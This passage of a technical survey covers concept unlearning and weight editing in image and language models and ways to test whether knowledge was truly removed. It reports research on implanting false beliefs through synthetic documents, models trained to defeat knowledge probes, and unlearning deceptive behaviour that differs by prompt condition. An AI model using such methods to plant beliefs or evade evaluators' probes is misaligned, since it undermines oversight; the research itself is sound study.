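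No method both removed the object at least 90% of the time when a prompt named it and kept at least 80% of the original model's success at drawing related concepts. STEREO removed the object 99.8% of the time but kept only 18% of that success. UCE kept 89% but removed the object only 81% of the time. TRUST, which was designed to protect other concepts, came closest to balancing the two, removing the object 94% of the time and keeping 76% of the success on related concepts.

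Methods that spared neighbouring concepts often left the model able to produce the target from indirect prompts. For example, a model that no longer drew a horse on request might still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack". With one such method, 24.5% of indirect prompts still produced the target.

The more a removed concept overlapped with related concepts, the more its removal damaged them. The model kept 32% of its ability to draw related buildings after STEREO removed castles, but only 2% of its ability to draw related animals after STEREO removed dogs. Tests of four methods on five more objects showed the same trend, but it was weaker and not statistically significant for any single method.

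Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, γ is how far activations for other concepts move on average, and L is how sensitive the images are to changes in activations. Besides overlap, the formula assumes that κ, a share of the target's own region, is also the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. That is doubtful when γ averages over every other concept, since castles and cars have little overlap with dogs. The measured damage to close neighbours is stronger evidence than the formula.

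In language models, overlap can also connect things that seem unrelated. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, made Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters forget certain people, places and other entities, then tested the models on entities they had not been asked to forget. On a scale from 0 to 1, knowledge of entities whose representations strongly overlapped with the removed ones fell by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.08 for a separate group of unrelated entities. When the models unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities instead, the drop for the first group was only 0.05. But the models may have forgotten more in one case than in the other, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

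### Setting up an unlearning run

The forget set should contain examples of the unwanted part without the part to keep. To remove water from a boat feature, for example, it should contain pictures of water with no boats. A forget set full of boats on water would penalise both properties, and the loss would not distinguish the one to remove from the one to keep.

The retain set should include the concepts closest to the one being removed, because those are most at risk. For example, it should include pictures of boats on land and of things that share directions with water, such as glass or sky in some networks. The results from Llama and Qwen suggest choosing these neighbours by the overlap of their activations as well as by meaning. Some neighbours should be kept out of the training data to serve as a test. In the Wikipedia experiment, unlearning damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects,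 which were absent from the retain set, more than knowledge of unrelated ones.

The probes described earlier help to choose the layer. If they can't distinguish boats on land from empty water at a layer, retraining has to separate the parts before unlearning starts there. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in representation misdirection, the layer where the loss applies can be chosen separately from the layers whose weights change. Wybitul and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 of 16 and updated layers 5 to 7. Updating fewer layers leaves more of the network unchanged but may miss copies of the knowledge elsewhere.

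A useful point to stop unlearning is when the model performs about as poorly on the unwanted part as a model that never learned it. Wybitul and colleagues stopped once the loss on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles. They treated any further rise as general damage rather than more forgetting. Training such a reference model usually takes too much compute for a large language model, but a smaller model or performance on invented facts may give a rough estimate of the loss to aim for.

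#### Signs of collateral damage

Scores on the retain set can stay high after unlearning has begun to damage the model, because training protects those examples. Testing on held-out neighbours therefore reveals the damage earlier. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), strengthening one term of an unlearning loss lowered accuracy on unseen knowledge that the model should have kept. Accuracy on the retain set fell only when the term was made another hundred times stronger.

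Comparing the damage to neighbouring concepts with the damage to unrelated ones helps to identify its cause. If both get worse, the training was probably too strong or went on too long. If only the neighbours get worse, the method is probably changing something they share with the target. In Stable Diffusion, STEREO preserved unrelated concepts 71% of the time and neighbours 18% of the time, so it damaged both, but neighbours much more.

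As with retraining, boats on land and empty water need separate scores. If both scores fall at the same rate throughout the run, at every setting, the network is probably losing the whole feature. Lowering λ or stopping earlier would then only preserve more of both parts.

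## Editing a stored association directly

Unlearning takes many training steps. Editing methods instead calculate a change to a few weight matrices that makes a language model give one new answer. Researchers developed them to correct wrong or outdated facts without changing anything else. Revising a compound feature requires a broader change, because the model would have to use one part of the feature differently in every context.

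### A layer as a key-value store

The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They ran the model on a prompt, such as one about the Space Needle, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, and feed-forward layers in the middle of the model contributed most of this recovery.

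Each feed-forward layer ends in a weight matrix W, which Meng and colleagues treat as a store of pairs. The key is a vector k that represents the subject, and the value is the layer's output Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for the matrix that returns exactly v\* for k\* and changes the old pairs as little as possible in squared error. The solution is

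Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the components of ordinary keys vary together. ROME gets k\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random contexts. It then uses gradient descent to search for v\*, an output that makes the new answer likely without changing the model's general description of the subject.

The edit also changes the value of every other key k, by

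(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine between the two keys. Suppose a layer's value is a single number measuring how strongly a subject suggests water. The keys are (1, 0) for "boat", (0.8, 0.6) for "ferry" and (0, 1) for "car", and W = (1, ⅓). Someone then sets the value for "boat" to 0.

| Subject | Value before | After, with C as the identity | After, with C from the boat and ferry keys |
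|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferry | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Car | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

If C is the identity, the edit to "boat" makes "ferry" lose 0.8, because their keys overlap by 0.8, and leaves "car" unchanged, because its key doesn't overlap with that of "boat". If C is computed from only the boat and ferry keys, the edit leaves "ferry" unchanged but alters "car". A real layer stores associations for far more subjects than it has dimensions, so C can only shift the unwanted changes to where they do little harm on average.

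This works well for single facts. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements for a model to adopt. After the edits, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the original for 100% of the statements and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it ranked the correct answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also taught the model the new statements, but reduced its score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

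#### Protecting the other keys

MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads many edits over several layers. If K holds the new keys and M the desired values, it changes each layer's matrix by

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The edit now balances the old keys in C against the new ones, so it may not fully reach its target. In the last column of the example, "boat" would fall only to 0.5 and "car" would rise only to 1.

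AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions orthogonal to the protected keys. Protecting "ferry" exactly requires a change along (0.6, −0.8) that is 1.67 times as large as the unprotected change. For keys with overlap ρ, the factor is 1/√(1 − ρ²). The same factor limits how cleanly a linear map can erase one feature direction and keep another. If two subjects have the same key, no edit to this matrix can change one subject's value and keep the other's.

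### Where a fact is located and where to edit it

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts stored in the model and compared how strongly tracing linked each fact to a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Much of that variance probably comes from the last layer, the only one tested where average success was not above 96%.

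Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agreed because they compared averages over many facts, and both averages peaked in the middle layers. For individual facts, the tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, tracing results and editing success were related, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

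An edit may succeed in a layer that doesn't store the association by adding a value strong enough to override the old one, which could remain in place. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that anyone has found or revised the unit that stored the association.

### One sentence or the whole concept

ROME's edits work in one direction. Changing what the model outputs about the Space Needle does not change what it outputs when prompted for Seattle's landmark, so a full correction needs two edits.

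*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. For example, if an edit moves a company's headquarters to Oslo, the model should also place them in Norway. On the paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, prominent editing methods often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that questions requiring two steps of reasoning were the hardest type, and that results get worse as the number of steps grows.

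Edits do spread to other associations, but often to the wrong ones. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's representations. The wanted changes may also depend on similarity, since *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work that analysed them by comparing the gradients of the edited fact and its related facts. This fits the example above, where the edit to "boat" reached "ferry" only because their keys overlapped.

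*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) reports the most exact test of an edit's consequences. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million parameters, on 204 million tokens about an invented world in which some properties make others likely. For example, where a person studied affects what their job probably is. Because they knew the world's rules, they could calculate what a rational reader of the corpus should believe after each edit.

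Each edit was a rank-one fine-tuning update, after which the model gave the new answer every time. When the edit should also have changed a second property, such as a person's job, the model was right about that property only 1% of the time. In one example, the edit changed the place of study the model gave but did not carry over to the same sentence with "is true" added.

School and job are correlated in this corpus, as boats and water are in the old pictures. If the model had combined them in a compound feature, changing one should have changed the other. It probably memorised each person's properties separately, so the edit changed one without affecting the other. However, the model was small and had not learned the meaning of words such as "not" and "or" even before the edits.

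### Representation shattering

Editing one fact can also damage unrelated facts. To find out why, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an invented world with 2,048 entities (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2024). The entities were arranged in three rings, each containing all of them in a random order. In each ring, eight relations linked every entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. The training text consisted of random walks along these links, written as alternating entities and relations.

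Changing a fact in this world has definite consequences, because giving an entity a new neighbour also changes which entities are two, three and four steps away. The experimenters held some facts out of training to test whether the model could infer them. Before any edit, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen. It did about as well on held-out reversed facts and scored 79% to 94% on new combinations of two relations. Its activations for the entities formed rings, with the entities in the right order.

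The experimenters then changed a single fact, replacing the right answer with an entity one to four steps further along the ring. They measured distortion as the size of the change in the distances between all pairs of entities in the activations, divided by the size of the original distances. The table shows the average effect of one edit on facts from a ring the edit did not involve.

| Steps from old to new answer | Accuracy change, ROME (points) | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | PMET | Distortion, ROME |
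|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −51.9 | −47.5 | −43.4 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −76.1 | −64.0 | −59.6 | −44.3 | 26.5 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −70.3 | −66.1 | −52.7 | 28.7 |

Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering. Edits of two steps or more badly distorted the rings in the activations, and the model then did almost as poorly on unedited rings as on the edited one. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy, by about 22 points with ROME and by 2 to 7 points with the later methods. Across the corrections made with ROME, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

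Damage grew with distance, but most of the increase came between one step and two. With the three later methods, distortion stayed between about 5 and 10 for all longer edits while accuracy kept falling, so distortion does not explain all of the damage. The toy model also had only 24 dimensions to represent its 2,048 entities, so its keys must have overlapped heavily. A single edit probably does far more harm there than in a full-sized language model.

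The pattern also appears in larger models, in a milder form. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the calendar in Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example changing the month eight months after January from September to August. As the error grew from one month to three, the circle of months became more distorted and accuracy on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The circle deformed in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, a model with a different architecture. They also edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in another country. The distortion was on average 15% greater when the new country was the farthest in the model's representations than when it was the closest.

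Changing a month's place in the calendar is still a smaller task than separating a compound feature. The network would have to represent boats and water with two independent directions instead of one shared direction, and these results suggest that such a large change would disturb whatever else uses the same directions.

### Many edits in a row

Since each edit covers one subject and one relation, revising a concept this way would take many edits. Over a long sequence, later edits overwrite earlier ones, and the model's general abilities can collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to repeated updates, which gradually distort the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices. Its method, REVIVE, filters out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions.

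Other recent methods keep working through many more edits than ROME's direct successors. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In Llama-3-8B, both its early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits, whereas AlphaEdit and other methods often lost earlier edits or produced broken text. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several methods that withstand many edits share one normalisation step, and that removing it causes immediate collapse. With this step, successive updates become nearly perpendicular and their size stays bounded, so early edits can make later ones more stable.

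*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that making 10,000 edits together in one batch still works well, while leading methods that make them one after another do much worse. The paper gives a sequential algorithm that produces exactly the same model as one batch. For a plain least-squares update with fixed target values, adding each edited key to C is enough to match the batch result, because later edits then protect the earlier ones.

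These successes mostly concern facts about different subjects. Making several edits to one subject is harder, probably because ROME-style methods take the key from the subject's name, so the edits all have nearly the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for this case. The method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Editing the parts of a compound feature poses a similar problem, because the parts also share a direction.

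### Erasing a concept from the weights

Some methods edit everything the weights store about a concept, rather than a list of facts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called PISCES. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each neuron, and PISCES breaks these vectors into latents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs. It finds latents whose most strongly promoted or suppressed words belong to the concept, and a person checks the selection. PISCES then gives those latents a negative value in the vectors where they are strong, rebuilds the vectors, and puts them back into the model.

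The experimenters erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of the original model's scores. For the last column, they retrained the model on text that was about the concept but did not contain the answers to the test questions.

| Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Target concept after retraining |
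|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Representation misdirection | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

The two fact editors did poorly, presumably because a concept takes part in too many relations to list. PISCES and representation misdirection, the unlearning method that pushes activations towards a random direction, performed almost equally before retraining. Retraining restored about two thirds of the knowledge that PISCES had removed and nearly all of what the other methods had removed. On Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT resisted retraining about as well as PISCES, but it cut the model's general knowledge score by over 40%.

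How well PISCES works depends on its dictionary. It worked best for concepts with clear latents, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. If a dictionary had one latent for boats on water, erasing it would remove both boats and water, whether the network or the dictionary had merged them. PISCES also leaves the attention layers unchanged, which may store some of the knowledge. The negative values push the layer's output against the concept, so a probe might still detect it with the sign reversed.

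### Teaching a new belief through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning revises a model without locating the stored association. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a new claim for granted, and the model being revised trains on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and a persuasive prompt, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. For each claim, they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

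They then measured how deeply the model held the belief. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that had learned this should use 450°F when writing code for a smart oven, account for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend the claim in an argument.

AlphaEdit did badly on nearly all of these tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief, even though the experimenters had turned every clause of the description into a separate edit. The prompted model used the claim in its tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. Document training passed most of the tests, and the variety of the documents was a major reason. In another test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

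The method was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a linear probe could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe may partly detect quirks of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary text.

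Inserting a fact with less training seems to produce a weaker belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on synthetic documents learned to adopt whatever facts a special section of the prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models abandoned these beliefs more easily in conversation than beliefs learned from 10,000 documents about a single fact. Another option is to teach new knowledge through stories and reasoning exercises. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that using stories to introduce knowledge helped in every setting tested, and that a model taught in five successive batches forgot only a little of the earlier ones.

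For a language model that associates boats with water, the equivalent would be a varied set of documents about boatyards, trailers and empty lakes. This is closer to retraining on new data than to editing, which may be why its effects extend further. But none of these experiments tested whether two parts of a compound feature ended up on separate directions. In the belief tests, standard probes classified the new claim as true and the old one as false, so the model could evidently still represent the old claim.

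### What a revised model should believe

Hase and colleagues argue that most edits have no clearly correct result. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the edit does not settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which experimenters rarely check. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or context to help interpret it. It is then hard to blame the editing method for failures to generalise, because nobody has established what the correct result would be.

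Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that an edit could revise. A model may imitate many authors with different views, in which case it is unclear whose belief the edit changes. And because its training data never changed, the model had no occasion to learn how to revise beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few gradient steps to produce a rational revision. They also mention evidence on the other side, that training for truthful answers may give a model more consistent views of its own and that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

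The long descriptions used in document training are a practical answer to the first objection. They state what else is true in the new world, such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year, so the model has less to guess. Another answer is to use invented worlds with known rules, and Hase and Nishi each built one. The objection still applies to one-line edits, because neither approach establishes what a model should conclude from such an edit alone.

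It is weaker when new data define the target. If boats and water are independent in the new pictures, a revised network should estimate each without relying on the other, and the four groups of test pictures show whether it does. An edit that specifies only that one boat is on land does not specify whether boats in general have become less likely to be on water, or by how much.

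## Testing whether a part was removed or only silenced

Output scores alone cannot show whether the water part of a compound feature was removed or only silenced. Most tests that can show this need a reference network, which has the same design and training but never learned that part.

Unlearning can also go too far, so the aim is to match the reference network. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared several methods with such a network. Gradient ascent and a related method raised the loss on the removed data far above the reference network's. At the same level of forgetting, methods that restored the model's earlier output probabilities came about twice as close to the reference.

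### The tests in order

Suppose someone has tried to remove water from a network and keep boats.

| Test | Result if water is gone and boats remain | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Show boats alone, water alone, both and neither | The output for boats is right in all four groups, and the output for water is no higher when water is present | If the output for water is tiny but still higher when water is present, the network still detects it |
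| Measure retained knowledge | Scores are close to the reference network's, even on neighbouring subjects | The procedure damaged the network |
| Train linear and nonlinear probes for water | They do no better than the same probes on the reference network | The activations still contain information about water |
| Put back the old readout for water | The output still doesn't distinguish pictures with water from those without | The change was mostly in the readout |
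| Retrain briefly on water | The network learns about as fast as the reference network | Faster learning suggests a leftover trace, and slower learning may be a sign of damage |

The test for retained knowledge comes early because a badly damaged network can pass the other tests simply because it is damaged. The probes also need balanced pictures. On the old data, a probe for water could succeed just by detecting boats, so even a perfect removal would appear to have failed.

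### A signal hidden below the threshold

Samanta and colleagues ran several of these tests on their small autoencoders, in which A and B have opposite directions. They kept the encoder (the weights that produce the hidden layer) fixed and trained the readouts with a penalty on B's output. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher output for B than an input without B (0.5 is chance).

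Across 100 networks, AUROC averaged 0.505 after suppression. The experimenters then restored one number in each network, the bias of B's output, from a copy saved before suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815.

B's output is ReLU(s + b), where s is a score computed from the hidden layer and b is the bias. Suppression had pushed s + b below zero for almost every input, so the ReLU output zero for nearly all of them. The scores were still higher when B was present, and raising b restored that difference in the output. A bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't correct scores that are in the wrong order.

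The recovery was partial. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The hidden layer still carried B, as expected, because the experimenters had kept the encoder fixed. The more informative result is that such a small repair partly restored detection, although it requires a saved copy of the old bias.

#### Why a higher output is not recovery

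The experimenters also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which turns negative numbers into positive ones. On inputs that contained B, this reduced the squared error for B from 0.397 to 0.229, nearly as low as the 0.223 achieved by the real repair, restoring the bias. But the AUROC was 0.159, far below chance.

To see why, suppose b is −1, and a feature of strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to the score if it is B and subtracts 0.5 if it is A. Then s + b is −0.5 for B alone and −1.5 for A alone. The absolute value turns these into 0.5 and 1.5, so the output for B is higher when only A is present than when only B is. On an empty input, the altered networks gave an average output of 0.766 for B. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have missed both errors.

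As with h = f₁ − f₂, an input with both features can make the same contribution to the hidden layer as an input with only one. For example, A alone at 0.3 contributes the same as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no readout can give the right value of B for both inputs.

#### When the encoder can also change

Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in 30 networks and let the encoder train at the same rate as the readouts. Restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe of the hidden layer scored 0.511. The average length of B's direction had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023.

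Although B was gone by those measures, a probe built from many small decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The experimenters then added random noise a tenth the size of the hidden layer's typical activations before suppression. This lowered the tree-based probe's score to 0.502, whereas the same noise had barely affected it before suppression (0.915). The networks still carried B, but so faintly that a little noise hid it. Whether this counts as removal depends on whether the stated tests include noise.

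The penalty on B's output was not the main cause of the shrinking. The experimenters showed this by starting from networks they had suppressed with a fixed encoder, letting the encoder train, and varying which outputs contributed to the loss.

| Outputs trained | Length of B's direction | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
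| The other 15, with B appearing as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Only B's | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs nearly erased B's direction, but only if B appeared in the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so it could not help to predict them, and its overlap with their directions added errors to their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises their loss by

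(σ²/n) vᵀHv

where v is B's direction, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training can lower this cost by shrinking v. Any part of v that the other outputs ignore costs nothing and stays.

This argument fails if B is correlated with the features to keep. In the old boat data, water is good evidence of a boat, so training the boat output would tend to preserve the information about water. In the new data, water no longer helps identify boats and only interferes, so training only on boat labels can also weaken the information about water in this way.

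The results also depend on the architecture. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the network still detected B almost as well as before. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. These networks were all small and used artificial features, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

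### Reading the erasure from the weights

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. Each formula was a list of clauses, such as "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄", and was true if at least one clause was true. After training, some neurons had large positive weights on exactly the variables of a clause, so the experimenters could see from the weights which clauses a network had stored.

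They treated each clause as a concept and erased one or two of them by gradient ascent, task-vector subtraction or distillation. For task-vector subtraction, they fine-tuned a copy of the network on the target clause and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights, using only data without the target clause.

The experimenters then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs. The table gives the median number of epochs before a network again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause.

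| Erasure method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task-vector subtraction | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

The distilled network never trained on the target clause, so it can serve as a rough reference. It took 17 epochs to learn the clause, while the networks from the other two methods took 7 and 10, which suggests that those methods left a trace of it. Recovery after training on unrelated clauses is even stronger evidence, since those data contained no examples of the target.

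These figures are for clauses that share no variables. When clauses did share variables, networks retrained only on the other clauses recovered sooner, after 25 epochs for gradient ascent and 6 for task-vector subtraction. In compound features, training that strengthens the part to keep may therefore also bring back the part that someone tried to remove.

#### Why recovery retraces the erasure

Retraining on other clauses might have worked by chance, if the erasure was so slight that any small disturbance could undo it. To check this, Kodama and colleagues calculated, for each neuron and clause, what fraction of the length of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the weight change during erasure. After task-vector subtraction, this fraction averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whichever data they used for retraining. A random change would give about 0.4 for clauses of four variables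 and 0.3 for clauses of eight. After gradient ascent, the averages varied more, from 0.71 to 1.00.

They conclude that retraining moves the weights back towards the original encoding. Their measure has two weaknesses. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training might change their weights together, and the measure doesn't show whether the weights moved backwards or forwards along the line. But the erased clause became recognisable again, which fits a reversal better than random drift.

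Distillation behaved differently because there was no old encoding to return to. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction left the weights for each clause pointing in almost the same direction as before, with an average cosine distance of 0.02 or less. After distillation the distance was about 1, so the old and new weights were unrelated. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's encoding of the other clauses leaves little room for another one, which would explain why it did not learn the target even from data that included it. However, they retrained it at a fiftieth of the learning rate used for distillation, so faster or longer training might have succeeded.

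### Relearning as a measure

A relearning test gives the unlearned network and the reference network the same brief training and compares how quickly they regain the removed part. Without the reference, quick relearning is weak evidence that the part was still there, because a capable network can learn many new things quickly. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) applies this comparison to image classifiers and treats it as a sign of retained knowledge when the unlearned network relearns much faster than a retrained one.

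Results from one dataset may not hold for another. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a type of handwritten digit regained less of it than the reference did, while those that had unlearned an attribute of faces regained more. The choice of training text also matters for language models. *BLUR* (2025) found that scores on removed subjects rose even after models were trained on text that had little to do with those subjects.

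Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied relearning in larger models. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the forget set, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, fell from 78.9% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on different amounts and kinds of data. The table shows its accuracy on the forget set afterwards.

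| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Data from the forget set | Data from the retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The model recovered fully when retrained on its own forget set and mostly when retrained on unrelated data. Part of this recovery was probably a general repair, because in similar runs with slightly lower learning rates, accuracy on retained data also collapsed, from 65.5% to between 6% and 14%, and came back with relearning. Changing the prompt, adding worked examples and compressing the weights all left accuracy on the forget set at 0.03% or less, so a model may still hold knowledge that prompting fails to recover.

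A much higher learning rate gave the opposite result. After relearning, the model scored only 2.1% on the forget set, but it was ruined, since it also scored only 1.8% on the retain set. Testing only the forget set would have wrongly suggested that the removal had succeeded.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to make a model forget lastingly without damaging it generally. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data, while accuracy on retained data fell by 14 points and then recovered slightly. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the model still answered more than a quarter of the forget set correctly and this test did not retrain it on the forget set, which restored accuracy best elsewhere.

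In the Yi-6B experiments, large shifts in the activations predicted poor recovery. But the size of the shift is a poor guide to recovery across models. Qwen3-14B recovered almost completely after an average shift of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered only partly after a shift of 1.3.

Slow relearning is no longer good evidence that a part was removed once a method trains for it directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay both as a goal of unlearning and as a score. For networks trained this way, the probes and the balanced inputs deserve more weight.

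### Looking inside larger models

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that a language model's activations can retain information that is completely absent from its output. For example, if moving the final activations along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the output probabilities do not change, however much information the activations carry along that direction.

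To look for hidden knowledge, researchers trained probes to write out answers from a single layer's activations. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In one case, an unlearned Llama model gave 2004 as the year of a party, but the probe gave the correct answer, 2005. Similar leaks appeared across three standard benchmarks. One unlearning method, representation misdirection, had looked successful in earlier tests with linear probes and multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse when the probes had to write answers.

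They then trained models to defeat such probes. After brief relearning on a set of news articles, these models scored 26.8 for verbatim recall, compared with 39.5 for the best rival method. The gap was smaller for knowledge of the articles' content, at 45.3 against 49.5. An evaluator would need a different kind of probe for these models because they were trained against this one.

A probe can also succeed after unlearning just by detecting differences between prompts. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models to stop behaving differently under two contrasting prompt conditions. Afterwards, probes could still tell the conditions apart with 93% to 99% accuracy, but they may only have detected which prompt the model received. Probes for the unwanted behaviour itself did little better than chance even before unlearning, so they could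 not show whether its internal cause had survived.

#### Patching in activations

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) measure unlearning without training a probe. They use the original model, the unlearned model, and a reference model that never saw the forget set. They run the original model on a fact from the forget set and replace one layer's activations with the reference model's, which lowers the log-probability of the right answer by D₁. They then repeat this with the unlearned model's activations, which lowers it by D₂. The layer's score is D₂/D₁, limited to between 0 and 1, and the final score averages the layers, giving more weight to those with a large D₁.

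A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are no more useful than the reference model's, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact. As a check, they scored one-billion-parameter Llama models trained without 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. In a comparison of 20 measures, theirs was the best at distinguishing models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not (AUROC 0.971). Because the score is capped at 1, a badly damaged model could also score 1, so the test should also measure retained knowledge.

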